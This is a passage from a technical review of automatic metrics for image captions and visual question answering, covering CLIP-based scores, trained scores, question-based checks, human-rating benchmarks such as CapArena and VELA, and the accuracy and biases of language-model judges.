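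A score trained on ratings also learns to reward whatever the raters valued, which for captions includes more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues examined the 100 captions on which EXPERT and people disagreed most and found that EXPERT's most common fault was penalizing missing detail too heavily. That would be a serious problem in visual question answering, where "white" can be a complete answer. The ratings are also noisy. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45 for ratings of the video captions that Koyama and colleagues collected to train RIGEL, lower than for the verdicts in the LAVE study.

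### Comparing parts of the image with words

As with Sentence-BERT, one invented detail may hardly change the single vector that CLIPScore uses for a caption. MSD-Score keeps a separate vector for each word and each patch of the image. It groups the vectors on each side into clusters, which Kan and colleagues describe as objects, attributes or relations, and then compares the two sets of clusters in both directions. One comparison, $D_{\text{omit}}$, is large if the image contains things that the caption leaves out. The other, $D_{\text{add}}$, is large if the caption contains things that the image doesn't support. The score is

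$$\text{MSD} = g - \alpha\left[\beta D_{\text{omit}} + (1-\beta) D_{\text{add}}\right],$$

where $g$ is the similarity of the whole image and the whole caption, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The weight $\beta$ depends on the caption's length $L$:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(L - L_0)/\tau}}.$$

The weight on omissions is one half at a chosen length $L_0$, close to 1 for much shorter captions and close to 0 for much longer ones, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it changes with length. Kan and colleagues reason that short captions mostly fail by leaving things out and long ones by making things up. This is sensible for captions but not for answers to questions, because a correct one-word answer leaves out nearly everything in the picture and would get almost the full omission penalty.

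A second version, Soft-MSD, is for comparing several captions of one image. It reduces the penalty when $g$ gives one caption a much higher probability than the others. With two captions, the full penalty applies if $g$ gives each a probability of 50%, but only a fifth applies if the split is 90% to 10%. A caption's score therefore depends on the other captions in the comparison, so adding a model could change the other models' scores.

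Separate word vectors don't solve the problem of word order. In a test of different ways to form the clusters, the best method picked the right caption in only 63.7% of pairs with two objects swapped. A cluster represents the meanings in a sentence but not how the sentence connects them.

CLIP processes the image and the text separately and compares them only at the end. BEiTScore instead puts the image patches and the words through the same model, so each word's vector can depend on the image, and the model outputs a score directly. Gomes and colleagues started from a model trained for visual question answering and trained it further in two stages. The model first learned to tell correct captions from false ones. A language model wrote many of the false captions by changing objects, actions, counts or relations, and others contained repeated or shuffled words. In the second stage, the model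 learned to predict human ratings.

Skipping the first stage hardly changed the larger version's correlations with human ratings, but it lowered accuracy on errors after the 77th token from 90.7% to 73.7%. A score can therefore correlate well with human ratings on standard caption benchmarks and still miss many factual errors. Gomes and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, which mostly have short captions and measure overall fit.

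BEiTScore's large lead over CLIPScore may not fully carry over to errors that models make on their own, because the long-caption test has nearly the same kinds of error as BEiTScore's training data, although a different language model wrote the test's errors.

### Checking a caption with questions

Another approach is to break a caption into facts and check each one against the image. Lee, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *QACE*, do this in four steps:

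1. Extract the noun phrases from the caption, such as "wave" and "surfboard".
2. Use a language model to write a question for each phrase, with that phrase as the answer.
3. Answer each question once from the caption and once from the image, using a visual question answering model. Another version uses a reference caption in place of the image.
4. Measure how similar the two answers are, and average over all the questions.

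The individual questions show where a caption went wrong. In one example, the caption mentioned a cow, but the answer from the image was "dog". But the method only checks what the caption mentions, so it doesn't penalise omissions.

Its accuracy also depends on the model that answers the questions. Three people checked 200 of that model's answers and accepted 69%. If mistakes were independent, the three answers for a true caption with three noun phrases would all be right about a third of the time ($0.69^3 = 0.33$). Current models would make far fewer mistakes.

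QACE's last step again has the problem of comparing short texts, because it averages Token-F1, BERTScore and the estimated probability that the question has an answer. In another example, the caption said "beach" and the answer from the image was "sand". Both were right, but their Token-F1 is 0.

VQAScore, a newer method that Gomes and colleagues tested, avoids this comparison. The score is the probability that a large visual question answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the text describes. VQAScore matched all the captions and images correctly in 44.8% of the Winoground cases, against 8.5% for CLIPScore, but its model has 11.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.15 billion for the small version of CLIP. It still measures only whether the text is true of the image, so if the image shows a red car, "The car is red" should score well whatever the question was.

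### Edits that keep the meaning

A score that tracks accuracy should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect whether the caption is right. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues tested five reference-free scores for this in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (May 2026). CLIPScore and PAC-S compare CLIP vectors, UMIC and FLEUR use other models to rate captions, and the fifth score is a rating from 0 to 10 by GPT-5.

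They chose photographs with one prominent object from three large datasets and wrote simple captions such as "There is a bed." Then they edited either the image or the caption. To check that the edits were harmless, they showed each of 480 pairs of original and edited versions to three annotators. A majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of pairs and equally good in 96.6%.

The table shows the median change in score on COCO images. The results for "cheap" and "expensive" exclude pictures of people.

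| Edit | CLIPScore | GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the image upside down | +6.9% | +6.8% |
| Move the object from top left to bottom right | +8.3% | +8.6% |
| Rotate the image by 10 degrees | +5.1% | +4.4% |
| Add "American" to the caption | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| Add "African" | −7.0% | −5.4% |
| Add "cheap" | +2.0% | +0.9% |
| Add "expensive" | −6.2% | −4.8% |

The GPT-5 judge was as sensitive as CLIPScore to changes in the image here. On three sets of rated captions, however, turning the image upside down raised the judge's scores by about 3% and CLIPScore by about 7%. This is odd, because an upside-down picture should not fit its caption better than the original does. The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the effect of a real error, such as naming the wrong object.

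The adjectives are a less clear case, because "an African bed" makes a claim the picture may not support. Agarwal and colleagues reply that "an American bed" is equally unsupported, so a score that penalised unsupported claims should fall by the same amount for both. They also found that adjectives whose CLIP text vectors were closer to those of words like "good" than words like "bad" tended to get higher scores (ρ of about 0.70 across seven cultural adjectives). Another possible explanation is that the photographs show more American and European objects than African ones, which would make "American" the better guess.

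True captions also scored differently depending on the picture. The median CLIPScore was 0.45 for the smallest objects and 0.62 for fairly large ones, even though "There is a dog" is as true of a small dog as of a large one. This helps explain why one pass mark doesn't work for all images.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often such shifts could reverse the order of two models whose scores differ by 0.7%. When the object was moved, the estimate was 36% for CLIPScore, 37% for PAC-S and 23% for the GPT-5 judge. For cultural adjectives, it was 16% for CLIPScore. These figures come from a simulation that gives each model a random shift taken from a single image and caption. Averaging over thousands of shared images should cancel much of the effect, so the risk for a leaderboard is probably much lower. The calculation is also inconsistent, because the paper reports probabilities above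 70% for a gap of 0.3%, but its published formula can't give a value above 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues reduce these shifts by measuring how much a score changes under each kind of edit and subtracting part of that amount. This cut CLIPScore's median shift for image edits from 5.4% to 2.7% and changed its agreement with human preferences between captions by less than one percentage point. The correction only works for kinds of edit that someone has already tested.

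## Agreement with human judgement on captions

Flipping a picture or swapping two words tests a single property of a caption score. To judge a score as a whole, researchers compare it with human ratings of captions, usually from some of the same six datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Judges and scale | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | 5,664 pairs of an image and a human-written caption | Three experts per pair, from 1 to 4 | Kendall's $\tau_c$ |
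| Flickr8k-CF | 47,830 such pairs | At least three crowdworkers per pair, yes or no | Kendall's $\tau_b$ |
| Composite | 11,985 captions, two by machines and one by a person for each image | Correctness, from 1 to 5 | Kendall's $\tau_c$ |
| Pascal-50S | 4,000 pairs of captions | 48 judgements per pair of which caption is closer to a reference | Accuracy |
| Polaris | Captions from ten models | 550 people, five-point scale | Kendall's $\tau_c$ |
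| Nebula | Captions for 32,978 images | 805 people, five-point scale | Kendall's $\tau_c$ |

Researchers using Flickr8k-Expert leave out the 158 captions that people wrote for the image they are paired with. The rest were written for other images, although some happen to fit. Pascal-50S comes from Vedantam and colleagues' original test of CIDEr. Raters for Polaris and Nebula considered fluency, relevance and descriptiveness together, so a low rating can mean that a caption is false, clumsy or vague.

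Human ratings take only a few values, so many captions tie, and the two versions of Kendall's correlation correct for this differently. Among $n$ captions there are $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order, $D$ the number in opposite order, and $T_s$ and $T_h$ the numbers tied on the score and on the human rating. If $m$ is the number of different values on whichever list has fewer,

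$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_s)(N-T_h)}}, \qquad \tau_c = \frac{2m\,(C-D)}{n^2(m-1)}.$$

Even an ideal score's correlation with human ratings may not reach 1. Suppose 70% of captions get the lowest of four ratings and 10% get each of the others. A score that has no ties and ranks every better-rated caption above every worse-rated one would have a $\tau_b$ of about 0.69 and a $\tau_c$ of 0.64. A correlation of 0.4 can therefore be better than it looks, and correlations from different datasets aren't comparable.

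### Correlations on the standard datasets

Kim and colleagues compared EXPERT with many other scores on all six datasets, and the table shows some of their results. DENEB, like Polos, is trained on human ratings. The last row is for GPT-4o, which rated each caption from 0 to 10.

| Score | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite | Polaris | Nebula | Pascal-50S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 72.9% |
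| CIDEr | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 76.8% |
| SPICE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 69.6% |
| BERTScore | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 79.1% |
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 80.7% |
| Polos | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 86.5% |
| DENEB | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 87.0% |
| EXPERT | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 82.9% |

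CLIPScore agrees with human judgement much better than CIDEr does on both Flickr8k datasets and on Composite, but about equally well on Polaris and Nebula. The Flickr8k result may come from that dataset's mismatched captions, since CLIP was trained to distinguish an image's own caption from those of other images. In Polaris, models generated the captions from the correct image, so the errors are subtler.

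The trained scores have an advantage on Polaris and Nebula, because EXPERT was trained on other parts of both datasets and Polos on other parts of Polaris. But they also match human judgements better than the older scores do on Flickr8k and Composite, so the benefit of training carries over to other raters.

Small differences in the table mean little. Kim and colleagues copied many of the figures from earlier papers. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) computed the scores themselves and got somewhat different figures. On Pascal-50S, they found 79.8% for CIDEr and 72.6% for SPICE, each three points higher than in the table. Choosing different references at random changed these averages by less than a point, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way.

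### What the standard tests leave out

The captions in these datasets are short, and the models are old. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) gives average lengths of 12.6 words for Composite, 11.4 for Flickr8k-CF and 9.4 for Polaris. Composite dates from 2015, and the newest captioner in Polaris is BLIP-2, from 2023. Length can greatly affect CIDEr. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports that when InstructBLIP was allowed to write 43 words on average instead of 10, its CIDEr score on COCO fell from 142.2 to 2.8, while its CLIPScore rose slightly.

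Many of the comparisons are also easy. The four kinds of pair in Pascal-50S, which Kim and colleagues report separately, differ greatly in difficulty.

| Pair of captions | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Polos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human captions, one of them for another image | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| One human caption, one machine caption | 91.5% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| Two machine captions | 64.5% | 70.4% | 79.0% |
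| Two correct human captions | 53.0% | 56.5% | 70.0% |

The first kind of pair raises every score's average but barely distinguishes between the scores. Both captions in the last kind are correct, so it measures which one is more typical, not which is more accurate. Comparing two machine captions is closest to what a benchmark does, and CIDEr agrees with human judgement on less than two-thirds of those pairs.

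BEiTScore does very well on the rating datasets, but Gomes and colleagues say these datasets don't systematically test counting, negation, spatial relations or who does what to whom. Training the larger version of BEiTScore on false captions raised its correlation on Polaris only from 0.622 to 0.632, but its AUROC on nocaps-FOIL from 0.755 to 0.888.

A metric can also agree less with human judgements but be better at detecting caption errors. SPECS, a variant of CLIPScore for long captions, had a correlation of 0.397 with human judgements on Polaris, compared with 0.529 for CLIPScore with the small encoder, but it preferred the true caption in 97.0% of the nocaps-FOIL pairs, compared with 87.5% for CLIPScore. It did worse than CLIPScore on SugarCrepe, which has more varied errors, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

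Berger and colleagues ran a test that is closer to measuring accuracy. People had corrected the mistakes in model-written captions, and a good metric should give the corrected version a higher score than the original. Excluding captions that needed no correction, BLEU-4 did this in 49.8% of 4,344 pairs, CIDEr in 54.3%, SPICE in 67.6%, Polos in 73.0% and CLIPScore in 80.8%. CIDEr was therefore barely better than chance, although its correlation with human ratings on Polaris was slightly higher than CLIPScore's in the same study (0.521 against 0.515). Polos agreed with ratings better than CLIPScore did on all five rating datasets, but it scored the corrected caption higher less often.

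### CapArena: people compare detailed captions

In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested caption scores on long descriptions from 14 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first asked people to rate single captions from 1 to 5, but the raters often disagreed because most captions covered the main content of the photograph. They then showed raters a photograph with two anonymous captions instead, and asked them to choose the better one or call a tie.

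More than ten graduate students made 6,522 caption comparisons, spending an average of 142 seconds on each. Some of the captions were detailed human descriptions from DOCCI, the dataset that supplied the photographs. Raters were instructed to judge captions on precision and informativeness and to penalize invented objects strictly. They were also told to ignore length unless two captions were about equally good, in which case a noticeably overlong one should lose.

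Cheng and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each captioner $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_j - \xi_i}}.$$

The calculation gives each captioner the strength that best fits all the votes. A captioner whose strength is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of the comparisons between them. GPT-4o came first and the human descriptions second, although GPT-4o won only 49% of their 83 direct comparisons.

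The votes reflect overall quality, not only accuracy. In one example, Llama 3.2 described a mural as showing a woman, and GPT-4o described it as showing a possible deity or spiritual figure. Cheng and colleagues consider Llama's description precise, but the rater preferred GPT-4o's because it was more informative.

#### Agreement per caption and per model

Caption-level agreement is the share of comparisons in which a score produces the same result as the rater, whether that is a preference for one caption or a tie. For most scores, Cheng and colleagues counted small differences as ties, setting the threshold so that ties were about as common as in the human votes. For model-level agreement, they replaced all the human votes with the score's results, ranked the models again and correlated the new ranking with the human one.

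In the table, "far apart" covers comparisons between models with very different ranks, and "close" covers comparisons between models with the most similar ranks. CAPTURE and VDC-Score both score detailed captions. CAPTURE matches objects, attributes and relations, while VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and answers that a language model checks against the caption.

| Score | Caption level, all | Far apart | Close | Model level, Spearman | Model level, Kendall |
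|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% | – | – |
| Prefer the longer caption | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.710 | 0.582 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 0.424 | 0.319 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 44.1% | 38.7% | 0.275 | 0.231 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | 37.8% | 38.7% | −0.279 | −0.209 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 0.785 | 0.582 |
| Polos | 47.9% | 52.6% | 46.2% | 0.420 | 0.363 |
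| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 26.6% | 35.5% | −0.574 | −0.451 |
| LongCLIPScore | 40.0% | 42.2% | 39.5% | −0.226 | −0.121 |
| FLEUR | 45.8% | 51.3% | 41.4% | 0.393 | 0.297 |
| CAPTURE | 52.5% | 60.1% | 47.9% | 0.613 | 0.538 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 68.7% | 46.0% | 0.890 | 0.736 |
| LLaVA-OneVision judge | 60.6% | 70.9% | 53.7% | 0.921 | 0.780 |
| LLaVA-Critic judge | 60.9% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 0.903 | 0.736 |
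| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 62.5% | 73.9% | 55.2% | 0.908 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4o judge | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 0.930 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o judge with a human reference | 62.7% | 73.3% | 56.0% | 0.943 | 0.846 |

Because of the ties, random guessing would agree with people less than half the time. If a tenth of the human verdicts were ties, random guesses with the same share of ties would agree 41.5% of the time. CIDEr is therefore probably no better than guessing on these captions, and CLIPScore is probably worse.

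CLIPScore also tends to rank better models lower. Its 77-token limit may contribute, but LongCLIPScore accepts longer texts and still correlates negatively with human judgement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the encoders behind these scores can't match the fine details of a long description to the image. CIDEr's length penalty may add to its problems, since detailed captions can easily differ in length by dozens of words.

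Choosing the longer caption matches human judgement more often than any of the older scores does, even though the raters were told to ignore length. METEOR's agreement with people is close to that of this rule in every column. Because METEOR gives extra weight to recall, much of its agreement may come from caption length.

#### Systematic bias

METEOR agrees with people on individual captions almost as often as the LLaVA-OneVision judge does, 57.6% of the time against 60.6%. Its ranking of the models matches the human ranking much less closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.785 against 0.921. The Kendall values imply that METEOR puts 19 of the 91 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 10 for the judge.

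Cheng and colleagues attribute this to systematic bias for or against particular models, which adding more images doesn't remove. They measured the bias by comparing each model's win rate according to the score with its win rate according to people. The two differed by an average of 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for the GPT-4o judge. The rule that prefers longer captions was particularly biased.

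On individual captions, the judge still agrees with a human rater less often than a second person does. When the models are far apart, the judge agrees 74.0% of the time and the second person 81.0%. When the models are close, the figures are 55.7% and 62.0%. The human figures come from only 100 comparisons per level, so they are approximate.

#### The automated version and newer scores

CapArena-Auto replaces the human raters with GPT-4o, which compares a new model's captions for 600 photographs with captions from three fixed models of different quality, using a human description as a reference. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A full test costs about $4.

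Cheng and colleagues report a 94.3% correlation with the human ranking, which is a Spearman correlation of 0.943 and not the share of verdicts that are right. The Kendall correlation is 0.824, which implies that 8 of the 91 pairs of models are in the wrong order. On the DOCCI benchmark, METEOR had a Spearman correlation of 0.859 and BLEU-4 had one of 0.341.

Later scores have matched this result without comparing captions in pairs. *BalCapRL* introduces b-CapScore, the harmonic mean of precision, recall and linguistic quality, and averages it over each model's captions. These averages have a Spearman correlation of 0.956 with the CapArena ranking. With 14 models, putting three pairs of neighbouring models in the right order is enough to raise the correlation from 0.943 to 0.956, so the difference is weak evidence that b-CapScore is better.

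The models in CapArena are now well behind the best ones. *VCap* (2026) had people check captions by newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 500 images. A judge model compared each caption with those from four other models and listed facts that the caption seemed to omit or get wrong. People then confirmed or rejected each item. Checking individual facts measures accuracy more directly than asking which caption is better, but the list misses facts that all five captions omit.

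### VELA: rating long captions on three aspects

CapArena gives one verdict per comparison, so it can't show whether a score detects false statements or only missing detail. Matsuda and colleagues collected separate ratings in LongCap-Arena, a dataset of 7,805 images with long captions from ten models. The captions average 101 words and the human references 131. In total, 1,020 people gave 32,246 ratings on five-point scales for three aspects:

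- Descriptiveness is how fully the caption covers the objects, attributes and relations in the image.
- Relevance is how free the caption is of wrong objects, attributes and relations, which makes it the aspect closest to accuracy.
- Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is.

Matsuda and colleagues also trained a new score, VELA, on these ratings. A small language model compares the caption with the references, Long-CLIP compares it with the image, and a final layer combines the results into a score for each aspect.

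To measure human performance, they asked six other people to rate the test captions, three for test set A and three for test set B. They correlated each person's ratings with the dataset's average ratings and averaged the correlations. The table shows Kendall's $\tau_c$ for both test sets.

| Score | Descriptiveness, A | Descriptiveness, B | Relevance, A | Relevance, B | Fluency, A | Fluency, B |
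|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.286 | 0.320 | 0.024 | −0.101 | 0.255 | −0.035 |
| CIDEr | −0.070 | 0.040 | 0.067 | −0.034 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| CLIPScore | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| Polos | 0.285 | 0.411 | 0.181 | 0.224 | 0.306 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4o judge without references | 0.541 | 0.436 | 0.368 | 0.373 | 0.209 | 0.252 |
| VELA | 0.564 | 0.540 | 0.400 | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.390 |
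| People | 0.561 | 0.489 | 0.466 | 0.526 | 0.245 | 0.244 |

CIDEr's agreement with human judgement is close to zero for every aspect. BLEU has some relation to descriptiveness but none to relevance, so a higher BLEU score on long captions is almost no indication of whether they contain errors. Polos also does much worse on relevance for these long captions than on the short captions of the standard datasets.

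Matsuda and colleagues call VELA's performance superhuman because it beats people at rating descriptiveness and fluency. However, VELA learned from ratings in the same dataset, while each of the six people worked alone. The comparison shows that VELA predicts the average rating better than one person does. People's low correlation on fluency also suggests that raters disagree about what fluent writing is, and VELA may have learned this group's habits.

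VELA does worse than people on relevance, by 0.066 on set A and 0.003 on set B. The gap on set B is too small to matter, and the gap on set A is also uncertain because the two sets have only 206 captions in total.

VELA's large errors often come from the references. Matsuda and colleagues found 25 cases in which VELA's score differed from the human average by at least one point on the five-point scale, 11 of them on relevance. In 12 of the 25, the references lacked detail or were inaccurate, and in three, VELA relied on them too much. VELA also tends to miss important objects that take up little of the image.

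The GPT-4o judge sometimes scored captions too high. One caption mentioned a bench and two parked cars that weren't in the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave it 0.47 for relevance and VELA gave it 0.46, but GPT-4o gave it 0.9.

### Which scores papers report

Researchers have been slow to adopt the scores that agree better with people. Berger and colleagues examined 314 papers on English image captioning from 15 major publication venues and found 71 automatic scores. BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE have been far more common than the rest since 2015. Newer scores have recently become more common, but the typical paper still reports only four or five scores in total.

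Reporting all five common scores adds little to reporting one. Berger and colleagues grouped 20 scores by how strongly they correlated with each other, and all five ended up in the same group. They also fitted a weighted combination of the five to human ratings from Polaris. On the Polaris test captions, the combination's correlation with human ratings was 0.523, compared with 0.521 for CIDEr alone.

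Combining different kinds of scores helps more. A weighted sum of nine scores, some of which use the image, reached 0.588 on Polaris, against 0.578 for Polos, the best single score. In one example, a caption correctly mentioned a blanket that none of the references included. The caption rated low on Polos and high on a score based only on the image, while human ratings fell in between.

Human evaluation has become less common. Every paper from 2010 to 2014 included it, but only 94 of all 314 papers did. Of those 94, only 19 reported whether the differences they found were statistically significant, and 6 reported how well the raters agreed. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a human preference for a new model is more than chance.

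Some recent papers use a wider mix of metrics. *RubiCap* (2026), for example, reports win rates from CapArena's judge, CaptionQA results, CAPTURE and SPECS scores, and a human comparison. It also includes ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU-4, although all the studies of long captions described here found BLEU weak.

### A good caption depends on its purpose

Berger and colleagues argue that no single standard fits all captions, and that papers often don't say what their captions are for. A caption for a blind reader has to replace the image, while a newspaper caption adds to the image or links it to the article. How specific a caption should be also depends on its purpose. "The Great Pyramid of Giza" may suit a travel guide, but researchers who test image understanding usually want only "a pyramid".

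In the standard rating datasets, raters are asked whether the text describes the image accurately without adding anything that isn't visible. Correlations with these ratings therefore apply to captions meant to replace an image. They don't show that a score will work for news captions, which often need information that isn't in the photograph.

Even among captions that replace an image, some readers want a full list of what the image shows and others want a single sentence. Sarto and colleagues propose scores that let users set their own priorities, such as detail, brevity or relevance to a particular field. Such a score would need separate human ratings for each purpose, because a single average rating hides differences in what readers want.

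## Language-model judges as a replacement

A language-model judge takes its instructions as ordinary text, so it can apply a different standard for each purpose without retraining. It can also treat "napping" and "sleeps" as equivalent, or identify the right answer within a long sentence. Many benchmarks therefore use a judge instead of a string rule or a similarity score. But judges also make mistakes, which can favour some models over others.

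### What the judge receives and returns

For a free-text answer, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. A program fills a fixed prompt with the question, the reference and the candidate. Some benchmarks also attach the image.
2. The prompt tells the judge what to assess, such as factual correctness alone, and how to format its reply.
3. The judge returns a yes/no verdict or a rating, often with a short explanation. In pairwise comparison, it receives two candidates and picks the better one or declares a tie.
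4. The program extracts the verdicts and averages them.

In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 small open models as judges of answers and captions about charts. Two of the models never replied in the required format, so the evaluation program couldn't use any of their verdicts.

A language-model judge that doesn't see the image can check whether the candidate answer means the same as the reference, but not whether either is true. Like exact match, it will therefore probably accept an answer that repeats a mistake in the reference, and it may reject a correct answer that no annotator gave.

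A judge that receives the image could in principle get both cases right, but it would have to interpret the image correctly, which is the ability the benchmark tests in other models.

### Agreement with people

Judges do best when they compare a short answer with a clear reference. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,157 questions about photographs, driving scenes, diagrams and other images. About 27% of the questions ask about something that isn't in the image, and an answer pointing this out can be worded in many ways. The benchmark's judge, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B, receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, but not the image, and returns a yes/no verdict.

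The judge was checked against human verdicts on 250 answers, balanced across tasks, image types, models and correctness. Exact match had a κ of 0.00 with the human verdicts. The published figures imply that it rejected all 250 answers, including about 120 that people had accepted. Qwen2.5-14B had a κ of 0.84, and the much stronger GPT-5.4 had 0.86. That difference amounts to about three answers in this sample, so the check gives no real reason to prefer the more expensive judge.

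Even with a κ of 0.84, about 8% of the verdicts were wrong. These errors matter for close results, such as the 1.3-point gap in answer accuracy between Gemini 3 (62.3%) and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning (61.0%). The balanced sample also raises κ. If 90% of the answers were right, the same 8% error rate on right and wrong answers would give a κ of only 0.65.

Agreement is lower for long explanations. *MobQA* (Asano, Kasuga and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions about people's movements, given as lists of times and GPS coordinates instead of images. Some questions asked for an explanation, such as how two days differed. People rated the answers for faithfulness to the data and informativeness. The table shows Spearman correlations between these ratings and the automatic scores, for data covering one day or one week.

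| Score | Faithfulness, day | Faithfulness, week | Informativeness, day | Informativeness, week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 judge | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Most of the judges' correlations were between 0.40 and 0.60, well above those of the older scores. The judges also did better than the older scores on most kinds of answer in LAVE, CUS-QA and MORQA. But a correlation of 0.5 is too low to rely on a judge's rating of any single answer.

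### Errors that judges overlook

Correlations don't show which mistakes a judge misses. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* by inserting errors into good outputs. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has more than 4,000 altered outputs with 40 kinds of alteration, and human annotators checked each one. Of these outputs, 1,726 are text answers about images, and the rest are generated images. An altered text answer might, for example, call a red car blue or describe a statue in a park that isn't in the picture. The benchmark also includes 473 harmless changes to text answers, such as paraphrases, which shouldn't lower the score.

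The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, and all received the image. Khan and colleagues tried several prompts and three set-ups. They counted a change as having "no effect" if the judge gave the altered answer the same score as the original, gave it full marks when a reference was available, or did not prefer the original in a pairwise comparison. The table shows the range of results for text answers across judges and prompts.

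| Set-up | Errors with no effect | Harmless changes with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no reference | 24.6–47.6% | 25.8–50.0% |
| One answer, with a reference | 15.1–21.8% | 17.3–26.1% |
| Original against altered answer | 11.6–22.8% | 12.0–22.5% |

The miss rates above 50% highlighted in the paper come from judging generated images. For text answers, judges without a reference missed between a quarter and a half of the errors. Giving them a reference reduced this to about a fifth or less, but the test was easy because the altered answer matched the reference except for the error. Paraphrasing the reference raised the miss rate from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen.

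Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison because it missed the fewest errors. But in pairwise comparison, the judges preferred the original to a harmless rewording about as often as they preferred it to an answer with a mistake. An ideal judge would score 0% in the table's first column of results and 100% in the second, but the pairwise scores are almost the same in both. Some of the judges' apparent skill at finding errors may therefore be a preference for unedited text.

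The harmless changes may have made some answers slightly worse to read, and a drop from 5 to 4 on a rating scale is less serious than a wrong verdict. A judge that only marks answers right or wrong might be less sensitive to wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest miss rates in pairwise comparison, but it also wrote the original answers, which may have helped it.

With longer reasoning, judges missed fewer errors when scoring single text answers, but generally missed more in pairwise comparison. Judges also sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score.

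#### Little use of the image

These failures may occur partly because judges make little use of the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges chose the same answer in a pair as people did, with and without the image. On the benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On the harder VL-RewardBench, it agreed 61.1% of the time with the image and 57.9% without it.

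Zou and colleagues found that judges tend to choose the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said the name wasn't visible, and the other invented a name and claimed it was written on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 59 points lower when they preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. The gap was 41 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Making the answers equally long reduced these gaps to 45 and 34 points, so length explains only part of them. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. On a balanced mix of the two kinds of pair, the judges' overall agreement fell to around 55%, close to guessing.

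One proposed remedy is to have the judge first correct both answers against the image, then compare the originals with the corrected text. This improved the judge's agreement with people by up to 9.8%. The judge in effect writes its own reference, so the task again becomes a comparison of texts.

### Inflated scores, position and length

Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, found that judges can also be too lenient. The task was to name the activity in a picture with a verb. Exact match works poorly here because "teaching" and "lecturing" can describe the same scene. Yao et al. marked eight systems' answers for 100 images by hand and compared the results with those of two judges. The table shows the percentage of answers that each method accepted for four of the systems.

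| System | Exact match | GPT-4o judge | GPT-4o mini judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, trained for the task | 62 | 90 | 88 | 82 |
| GPT-4o mini, free choice of verb | 18 | 80 | 77 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini, list of 504 verbs | 16 | 75 | 78 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, list of 504 verbs | 16 | 52 | 52 | 47 |

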